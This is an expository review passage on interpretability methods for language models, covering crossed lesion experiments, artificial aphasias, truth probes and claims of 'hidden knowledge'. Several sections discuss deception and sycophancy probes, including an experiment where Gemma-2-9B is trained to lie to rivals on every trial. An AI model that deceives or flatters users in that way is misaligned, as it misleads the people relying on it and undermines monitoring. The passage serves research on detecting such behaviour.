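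Testing one size of lesion is rarely enough. A small lesion may leave accuracy on both tasks near normal and a large one may reduce both to chance, and either would hide a crossover. Removing the same number of directions for each property also doesn't guarantee equal damage. The experimenter can remove, say, 1, 4, 16 and 64 directions for each property and plot accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other. If the points for both erasures lie on a single rising curve, one resource can explain them all. If erasing truth mainly lowers accuracy on the truth task and erasing wording mainly lowers accuracy on the wording task, the points form two separate curves.

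Another option is to compare lesions of equal severity. *Reading Without a Reader* measures severity as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the lesion, a measure that favours neither comprehension nor production.

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used activations from six models to predict brain scans of people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French. When they set to zero a small set of parameters that mattered for all three languages, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%. But the lesion was severe. In one model, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, leaving the model almost unable to predict text. Removing random parameters did less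 harm, but Cui and colleagues accept that this doesn't fully rule out general damage, and they recommend varying the lesion size and matching lesions on overall performance.

Their smaller lesions, each aimed at one language, did produce a crossed pattern. In their example model, each lesion made activations worse at predicting human brain activity, most of all for native speakers of the matching language. This doesn't show that the model lost one language and kept the others.

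### Four domains in six models

The largest crossed experiment on current models starts from tasks instead of probes. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Eight of the tasks were about language, 20 about formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine about physical reasoning and nine about social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar inputs with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".

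To find the neurons behind a task, Han and colleagues gave each neuron a score:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

The bracket is the difference in the neuron's activity between the two inputs. The gradient $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer responds to that neuron. A neuron therefore scores high only if its activity differs between the inputs and also affects the answer. They took the top 0.1% of positively scoring neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model.

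They then ran the model on a different task and replaced the activity of those neurons with the values they would have had on that task's alternative input. For example, they could find the neurons for addition and test their effect on logic. On average, this lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The losses for each domain, in percentage points, were:

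| Domain | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear crossover. Lesions to language neurons severely impaired language tasks and had almost no effect on other tasks, while lesions to formal-reasoning neurons severely impaired formal reasoning and had almost no effect on language. The lesions contained equal numbers of neurons, so each domain's lesion serves as a control for the others. Physical reasoning also showed a dissociation in both directions, although untargeted tasks were less spared. Neither comparison for social reasoning reached significance ($p = 0.074$ and $0.146$).

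The crossover held at four lesion sizes in Qwen2.5-32B, but it became less selective as the lesions grew. Averaged over domains, replacing 0.05% of the neurons lowered performance by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points on other domains' tasks. Replacing 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The highest-scoring neurons are evidently the most specialised, and a larger lesion includes many neurons that several domains share.

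The type of lesion matters more. Replacing a neuron's activity with its value on the alternative input keeps it within the normal range, but also pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with two lesions that only remove information, setting each neuron to its average activity or to zero. Lesioning the formal-reasoning neurons had lowered formal reasoning by 32.9 points, but the loss was only 8.0 points with average activity and 6.2 with zero. The equivalent loss for physical reasoning fell from 14.9 points to 1.8 and 3.7. Each domain's neurons still mattered most for its own tasks, but the model kept most of its ability without them. The headline figures therefore reflect how strongly these neurons can push the model towards a wrong answer more than how much the model needs them.

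Tasks in one domain also tend to have similar answers. All nine arithmetic tasks end in a number, so some of the shared neurons might help output numbers rather than do arithmetic. Han and colleagues found that similarity in the meaning of the prompts did not account for the overlap, and that GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

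Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, address the vocabulary problem more directly, though only for language and arithmetic. They found that in five models, the kind of task explained most of the similarity between circuits, and shared input and output vocabulary explained less.

These experiments supply only the behavioural half of the design needed to support a claim about a probe. They show that partly different neurons support grammar and arithmetic, but not that those neurons contribute the property a probe decodes from the activations.

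### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Other researchers look for dissociations within language. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak in short, effortful phrases with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that lesions to different model components can produce output resembling each type. Two later studies suggest that the resemblance is fairly superficial.

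*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models by asking them to retell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. A classifier trained mainly on recordings of people doing the same tasks judged whether each answer resembled Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, another type of aphasia, normal speech or machine gibberish. The search for lesions covered attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. It switched off heads one at a time and ranked them by how far switching each one off moved the answer towards the target type. It then switched off more and more of them together until the classifier gave that type a probability above one half. Finally, it restored every head that wasn't needed for the effect.

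The search succeeded for Broca's aphasia in 15 of 22 combinations of model and story, and for Wernicke's in 17. But the two lesions in the same model shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, and the total overlap was three times chance level. A head that made an answer more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too (median rank correlation 0.93).

On new prompts, the lesioned models produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. They still got a median of only 4 out of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 before the lesion, so the damage was general. The lesions looked specific only in the answers that the search had used to choose the heads, where the stopping rule guaranteed success.

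Adding directions to the activations worked better. The researchers subtracted the average activation for transcripts of healthy speakers from the average for speakers with one type of aphasia, then added the difference while an intact model was writing. Two experts labelled the answers to new prompts:

| Direction added | Answers | Broca-like | Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca | 76 | 44 | 9 |
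| Wernicke | 77 | 13 | 44 |

(An answer counts if either expert chose the label.)

This is a crossover, and it appeared on prompts not used to choose the settings. It is weaker than a crossover between two abilities, however, because each expert could give each answer only one label, so more Broca-like answers left room for fewer Wernicke-like ones. Adding a direction also shows only what it can make a model do, and testing whether the intact model relies on it would require removing it.

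The same study shows how misleading a result can be without random controls. Removing the aphasia direction from a lesioned model stopped the aphasia-like speech in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the resulting answers were gibberish. Removing a random direction instead stopped the aphasia-like speech in almost as many cases, 50 or 51.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged seven types of weight matrix, one layer at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. They did not search for lesions that matched a diagnosis. Four of the matrix types belong to attention and three to the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a matrix's weights to zero. The researchers then used a language model to check the outputs for 21 symptoms from a clinical test adapted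 to text.

At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after attention lesions and 59.4% after feed-forward lesions, so overall severity was similar. But feed-forward lesions led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention lesions had relatively more effect on fluency and on errors resembling mistakes in the sounds of words. The distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), rising to 8.05 when the lesion removed the whole matrix. The difference remained when Roll and colleagues matched lesions by the number of symptoms.

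The profiles cross, because each kind of lesion produces more of some symptoms than the other. But the differences are only a few percentage points, and neither kind spares an ability that the other destroys, so the results do not amount to a double dissociation. The comparison with people also counts against the idea of artificial Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. In a sample that clinicians had labelled, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, compared with none of 255 from lesioned models.

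### A double dissociation without a lesion

Some researchers use "double dissociation" for results from probes alone. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, gave models sequences of words that followed abstract patterns, such as ABBA in "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained one probe to identify the pattern and tested it on a different set of words. They trained another to identify the last word the model had processed. In the middle layers, the pattern became easier to decode and the last word became harder to decode. Zhang and colleagues call this a double dissociation.

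This dissociation is in what the probes can decode, so it can't replace a pair of lesions. The probes also read only what each layer adds to the running activation, so a middle layer that adds little about the word's identity may leave earlier information about it in place for later layers to use. Training on one vocabulary and testing on another is still a good control for memorised words.

Zhang and colleagues did use lesions in a separate test. They ranked attention heads by whether they seemed to combine information or merely preserve it, then removed growing numbers of them from a model solving school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the combining heads first, more slowly when they removed heads in random order, and slowest when they removed the preserving heads first. Varying the number of heads and including a random order are strengths of the design. But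 they tested only one task, so it remains possible that the preserving heads matter less for every task. A double dissociation would require a second task, such as copying a list of words, in which removing the preserving heads lowers accuracy more than removing the combining heads.

### One pass in 300 tests

The more pairs of lesions and tasks researchers test, the more likely it is that one of them will cross by chance. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, used activations from six small language models to predict recordings of brain activity. Jia then removed information about one feature at a time, such as how unexpected a word is or where a phrase ends, and checked whether predictions worsened most for the brain activity associated with that feature. One of the study's 300 tests for double dissociations passed.

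Suppose no real effects exist, and a test passes if two independent differences each reach significance at the 5% level. The chance of a false pass is then $0.05^2$, or 1 in 400, which sounds safe. Over 300 tests, though, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{400}\right)^{300} \approx 0.53$$

A single pass is therefore about what one would expect from noise. It gets worse if single dissociations are common. When one of the two differences is real and easy to detect, only the other has to arise by chance, so the false-pass rate climbs to 5%, or 15 passes in 300. (Tests that reuse the same data are not independent, so the exact figures would differ.)

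Jia did not count the pass because the intact activations had not predicted brain activity better than controls such as activations shifted in time. If a model's features have no demonstrated advantage over controls, a drop after removing one of them is hard to interpret.

The simplest protection is to choose the two lesions and two tasks in advance. An experimenter who wants to search can use half the data to find a promising pair and the other half to test it. *Reading Without a Reader* uses a permutation test that covers all the components together. In its basic form, such a test shuffles the data many times and records the largest effect at any component after each shuffle. An effect in the unshuffled data must exceed 95% of those maximums, so searching more components raises the threshold.

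### Exact lesions and hidden backups

Language models remove many of the difficulties of studying patients. An experimenter can disable the same 2,000 neurons in identical copies of a model, test each copy on thousands of questions, and then restore it exactly. The experimenter also knows what the model could do before the damage, and its weights don't change afterwards, so it can't relearn a lost ability.

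A lesion can be limited to part of a task. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, disabling the heads while the model wrote its answer but not while it read the prompt eliminated the aphasia-like speech in 53 of 54 cases. The impairment therefore depended on how the model had processed the prompt.

Large models have a lot of redundancy. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after removing a component from any single layer they tested. When they damaged several layers at once, removing 25% of the weights in one type of feed-forward matrix caused repetitive loops in 41% of responses, compared with 2% for one type of attention matrix.

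Backup pathways are a particular problem for crossed lesions because a double dissociation requires each lesion to leave the other ability intact. Suppose either of two components can supply a statement's truth to the later layers. Removing either one leaves accuracy on the truth task at 90%, but removing both lowers it to 55%. An experimenter who tried only single lesions would conclude that neither component was involved in the task. If a wording lesion included one of them, truth accuracy would stay at 90% and the lesion would look more selective than it was. Testing the components together as well as separately would reveal the backup, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs, so an exhaustive search would need a very strict correction for multiple testing.

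## When the tests support a claim that a model knows something

Suppose a truth probe scores well on new statements and doesn't respond to plausible wording, and removing its direction impairs the network's judgments of truth but little else. These results would be strong evidence that the network encodes something close to truth and uses it. Whether the network also knows, for example, that Paris is in France depends on what knowledge requires.

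### From information to belief

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long philosophical tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. A successful probe is evidence that activations carry information about a property in the same way. But smoke can't be wrong about fire in the way that a belief can be wrong about its subject.

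In *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

The third criterion suggests a test with statements that the model gets wrong. If a model consistently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a representation of what it takes to be true should mark that statement as true, and the model's answers to related questions should be consistent with the mistake. If a probe marks the statement as false, either the model has knowledge that it doesn't express or the probe measures something other than the model's beliefs.

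*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes part of this account. It drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain why a system succeeds or fails. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because that makes claims about what a model represents much less general.

For beliefs in particular, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

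- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** a statement and its negation get opposite values, a paraphrase gets the same value, and the method also works on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity:** one way of decoding works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model's output depends on the representation in the way that it would depend on a belief.

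Experimenters can measure accuracy, which corresponds to Harding's information criterion, by checking how well a probe decodes the information from held-out data. Random-label controls help to show whether the information came from the activations or from the probe's own training. To test coherence, they can edit the text. Negating a statement should reverse its score, but rewording it should not. Discriminant evidence also requires this. To test uniformity, experimenters can apply the probe to topics absent from its training data. Testing use requires erasing the information, preferably with crossed lesions.

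Use is the hardest to establish, because a belief isn't tied to a single task. If an experimenter changes a representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But a belief that umbrellas keep people dry could affect many different outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing the model's activation for the umbrella belief towards "false" made it recommend the newspaper, that would be better evidence of belief than a changed answer to "true or false?"

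The requirement that a network represent truth the same way across subjects is partly for convenience. A network that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single probe could read them.

A belief counts as knowledge only if it is true and, according to most philosophers, the believer is not right merely by luck. Researchers who use a probe to claim that a model knows that p therefore need evidence that the model reliably represents p as true and that this representation guides its behaviour wherever p matters.

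### The first truth probes

Early truth probes for language models were mostly judged by one criterion at a time. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used accuracy. They trained classifiers on activations from true and false statements, and the classifiers did very well on held-out statements. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes were trained on other negated sentences.

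Burns and colleagues (2022) relied on coherence and used no truth labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes each statement in an affirmative version $x^+$ and a negative version $x^-$, and looks for a probe $p$ that minimises

$$\left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to both.

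A probe for truth minimises this loss, but so do probes for many other properties. If half the statements are about Europe, for example, a probe could give a probability of 1 to the affirmative version of every statement about Europe and to the negative version of every other statement, and 0 to the rest. Its loss would be zero, whichever statements were true. A linear probe can do this if the activations encode the XOR of whether a statement is about Europe and whether it is affirmative. LLaMA-2-13B's activations encoded the XOR of several arbitrary pairs of properties.

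Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that unsupervised probes can pick up a prominent feature unrelated to truth. Herrmann and Levinstein raise a similar objection with properties much closer to truth. The property "most Westerners believe this" is also roughly coherent, and it will agree with truth almost perfectly on any dataset of settled facts.

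Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use a candidate truth direction. They asked models whether statements were true or false, shifted the activations along that direction, and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, recount that the difference between class averages had the largest effect, although logistic regression classified statements more accurately in the smallest model. In their own experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, logistic regression was better for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, and the difference between averages was better for steering. They found the reverse for sycophancy (deference to a user's stated belief). The direction that classifies most accurately is therefore not necessarily the one that most influences the network.

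Marks and Tegmark's test is evidence that the model uses the direction, but in a task that is itself about truth. It doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when it gives advice or writes a story.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Plausible wording and truth don't always coincide in ordinary statements, so an experimenter can find cases where they conflict. In the worst case, two properties agree on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily this can happen when researchers train a probe on honest behaviour and then use it to look for deception.

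In the experiment, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so fitting a truth probe to these trials is the same calculation as fitting a probe for the prescribed answer and gives the same weights. More ally trials can't show which property the probe tracks. Random labels can't either, because there is only one probe to test.

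On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one where the bit is 0. Counting ties as half, the AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer are

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0), \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

Together they cover every possible outcome once, so

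$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

This holds for any model and any layer, because it follows from the labels alone.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals on every evaluation trial. Over three training runs, final-layer probes fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. Their AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994, so they could have been detecting the answer the model was about to give. The low AUROC for truth therefore does not establish that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

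When Jayabahu fitted probes to ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, they scored 1.000 on the same rival activations. The bit was still readable. (These probes had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement.)

Probes that classify honest data perfectly can still disagree on deceptive data. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted to the ally trials of each version had AUROCs for truth between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A probe fitted on another version and then frozen stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. Comparing only the refitted probes would have suggested that the wording of the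 instruction changed how the model represents truth.

Recovering the bit does not show that the model believes it, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore built a second version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance until layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is good evidence that the network computed something. But in another Gemma model, directions fitted to stated bits fell as low as 0.282 on inferred ones, so they were not general truth directions.

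There is also little evidence that the model uses the direction that best predicts the truth. In the Gemma model that always lied, adding the mixed probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. In a Gemma model that had only been instructed to deceive, the share of truthful answers on rival trials with a bit of 1 ranged from 0.365 to 0.524 when different amounts of that direction were added at layer 32. With the direction from ally trials alone, which predicts the truth much less accurately, the share ranged from 0.161 to 0.929. Even this larger effect could be a general push towards answering "1", because the experiment added the same direction on every trial.

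### How far a truth direction transfers

If a network has one representation of truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others.

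Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth failed on two datasets about lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one dataset, the model gives sycophantic answers, dropping its original answer to agree with a user. In the other, called "expectation-inverted", a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth.

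The labels change meaning in the expectation-inverted data, where a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score 0 and one that perfectly tracked compliance with the user's expectations would score 1. The score of 0.55 fits neither. The 0.28 is easier to explain, because a probe that learns partly from literal truth with reversed labels will tend to rank ordinary statements backwards. Reversing its scores gives an AUROC of 0.72.

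The sycophancy result has other possible explanations. Its label marks whether the model changed its answer, not whether the answer is false. The questions also come from science and mathematics exams, and truth probes often do worse on questions that take several steps.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside more specific ones, and that a probe trained on a single dataset can miss the general ones. The evidence that general directions exist is weaker than it looks, because the correct label in the combined data usually matches the truth but is reversed when the prompt asks for dishonesty. The probe therefore has to pick up an XOR of truth and context, which may be as incidental as the arbitrary XORs in LLaMA-2-13B.

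Steering gives another reason for doubt. In Llama-8B, Ying and colleagues shifted activations along each direction and measured the log-probability advantage of correct answers over incorrect ones. The dataset-specific directions increased this advantage by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, but Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, useful for monitoring the model but not for controlling it.

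They also found that transfer depends almost entirely on one measure of similarity between two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect there, another will naturally do well to the extent that its scores agree. The practical lesson is that ordinary cosines can make two probes look more different than they are.

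Poulis and colleagues found that asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "Is the following correct?" made the truth directions for simple facts almost orthogonal to those found without the question. Their transfer results are easier to interpret. At layer 25, a probe trained only on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on city statements, including negated ones and pairs joined by "and". The training data contained no cities, so the probe can't have learned the geography from it.

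When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, the average rose to 1.0. The model may work out truth more clearly when asked. The rise could also be Jayabahu's problem again, because the probe now reads the activation just before the model answers, and a correct statement calls for a "yes" for both sums and cities.

Transfer was much worse when judging a statement required intermediate results. The probe for single sums did considerably worse on expressions with two operations and worse still with three. A probe trained on statements counting how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on the same task with five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82.

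Probes on earlier layers failed in a different way. From layers 4 to 10, those trained on plain city statements had AUROCs close to 0 on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues compared a general truth direction with one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. The two were roughly equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. An experimenter who probes only one layer could therefore report success or failure depending on the layer.

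Most transfer experiments change several things at once. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* separates three of them. The researchers took 500 exam questions with correct and incorrect answers, and had a language model rewrite them as textbook prose, patients' questions, clinical notes and casual chat. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.775, and it fell as follows:

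| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Style of writing | 0.095 |
| Question collection: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Question collection: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions made no difference (0.559 against 0.561). The researchers suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, though they infer this by elimination. If they are right, the probe partly learned what wrong answers look like in one exam.

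The study also included a direct question to each model about whether an answer was correct. On the two larger models, the probability of "Yes" separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as the probe did. For those models, the probe gave no clear evidence of knowledge beyond what direct questioning showed.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

Some researchers claim that probes reveal more than models say. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define this "hidden knowledge" precisely and measure it in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$. Given a method $S$ for scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs that $S$ ranks correctly:

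$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more often than any score based on its output probabilities does. This measure of ranking is essentially an AUROC within one question.

Gekhman and colleagues asked language models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong. They compared a linear probe with three output-based scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher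 than that of the best output-based score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These differences are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 counts as 40%.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two candidate answers were correct and four were wrong, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma's generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, its own verdict on each answer ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Gemma therefore knew the answer perfectly under the definition, but the probe gave "Volvo" only an 8% probability of being correct, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 6.5%, so meeting the definition requires much less than believing the answer.

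The trained probe probably didn't supply the knowledge itself. It can't have memorised the facts, because Gekhman and colleagues removed any training question that appeared in the test set and took further steps to prevent overlap. It also can't succeed merely by detecting which questions are easy, because it has to rank answers to the same question. The researchers trained it mostly on questions that the model could answer, so that it would learn to recognise correct answers rather than the model's general uncertainty.

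But the probe could have learned from its 2,000 training questions to favour certain answers, because some record companies and manufacturers are the right answer to many questions. A control task could test for this by giving each answer the same random label in every question where it appears. Gekhman and colleagues report no random-label control, and shuffling labels one question at a time would not have tested for this.

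The correct and incorrect training examples also differ in style. Every correct one matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual answers more likely. The probe may have partly learned to recognise how the dataset names things.

This bears on the paper's most surprising result. In 9% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since the spouse questions, for example, averaged over 200 different candidates each. Style is harder to rule out, because the added answer came from the dataset and the wrong ones came from the model. Gekhman and colleagues could test this by adding a decoy, such as the correct answer to a different question about authors. The decoy would be wrong but have the dataset's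 style, so a probe that often ranked it first would not be detecting knowledge.

The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples, while the output-based scores involved no training. A fairer test would train a small classifier on the three output-based scores using the same 2,000 questions. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, and beating three untrained ones is only partial evidence that it does.

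The model's default answer was correct 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy to 23.7%, while choosing the answer with the highest generation probability raised it to 22.3%. Gekhman and colleagues don't include the model's own verdict in this comparison, although it was the best output-based score in every setting.

A model's verdict on whether an answer is correct provides evidence of unexpressed knowledge without a probe. Models could often recognise a correct answer that they were unlikely to generate. Gekhman and colleagues compare hidden knowledge to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in that state usually show that they know the word by recognising it when someone else says it, and the closest equivalent for a model is to ask it whether an answer is correct.

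Information that only the probe can find is harder to call knowledge. It doesn't appear in the model's answers even when someone asks for it directly, so we lack evidence that the model uses it. It may still affect other behaviour, such as how the model answers a related question, and experimenters could test this by erasing the information. Until they do, "encoded but unexpressed information" would be a safer description than "hidden knowledge".

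### Why a failed probe doesn't show ignorance

A probe can fail even when the network encodes the property. In Jayabahu's game, one truth probe failed, but another linear probe recovered the bit perfectly from the same activations. A score of 0.5 would have shown only that the first probe's direction was uninformative on the test data.

Probes often fail because of their training data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes for deception and sycophancy on ten datasets, and many transferred poorly to other datasets. They then reduced each activation to three numbers, its positions along the main directions that separate honest from deceptive personas, or blunt from flattering ones. Probes trained on these three numbers transferred better for most pairs of datasets. The three numbers can't contain more information than the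 original activations, so the original probes must have missed something usable.

The network may also encode the property nonlinearly, at another token, or in another layer. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their linear probe is one of many ways to read activations.

A probe's failure is more informative when the same method succeeds on comparable facts that the model clearly knows. If a probe works on well-known cities but is at chance on obscure ones in otherwise identical sentences, and the model also answers questions about the obscure cities at chance, the model most likely doesn't know those facts. This argument depends largely on the model's answers. Poulis and colleagues didn't relate their probes to the models' answers, so their poor results on three-operation sums could mean either that the model can't judge those sums or that the probe can't detect its judgment.

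### Which tests each claim needs

A model can also show that it knows something by correctly answering questions asked in many different forms, and many philosophical accounts of belief require no particular internal representation. The table below covers claims that rest on a probe. Its example is a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on single sums at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied to statements about cities without asking the model to judge those statements.

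| Claim about truth | Tests it needs | The probe trained on sums |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Score on held-out data, compared with chance | Supported. The average AUROC on city statements was 0.96. |
| Encoded accessibly | A simple probe; a control task or training data that can't teach the answers; comparison with an untrained network | Largely supported. The probe is linear and saw no cities in training. |
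| Specific to the concept | Conflict cases; edits that change only a nuisance attribute; invented names; cases where truth and the expected answer differ | Partly supported. To average 0.96 over three tasks, it must have scored at least 0.86 on negated statements, where plausible wording usually points the wrong way. Familiarity with the names could still affect its scores. |
| Used | Erasure, with a refitted probe to check that it worked; random ablations; a second erasure and task to look for a crossover | Unknown. Poulis and colleagues left the link to the model's behaviour for later work. |
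| Known | All of the above, plus coherent scores across rewording and logical combinations; transfer to other subjects; statements that the model gets wrong; effects on tasks where the fact matters | Not yet supported. There is no evidence of use, and transfer weakens when sums have more than one operation. |
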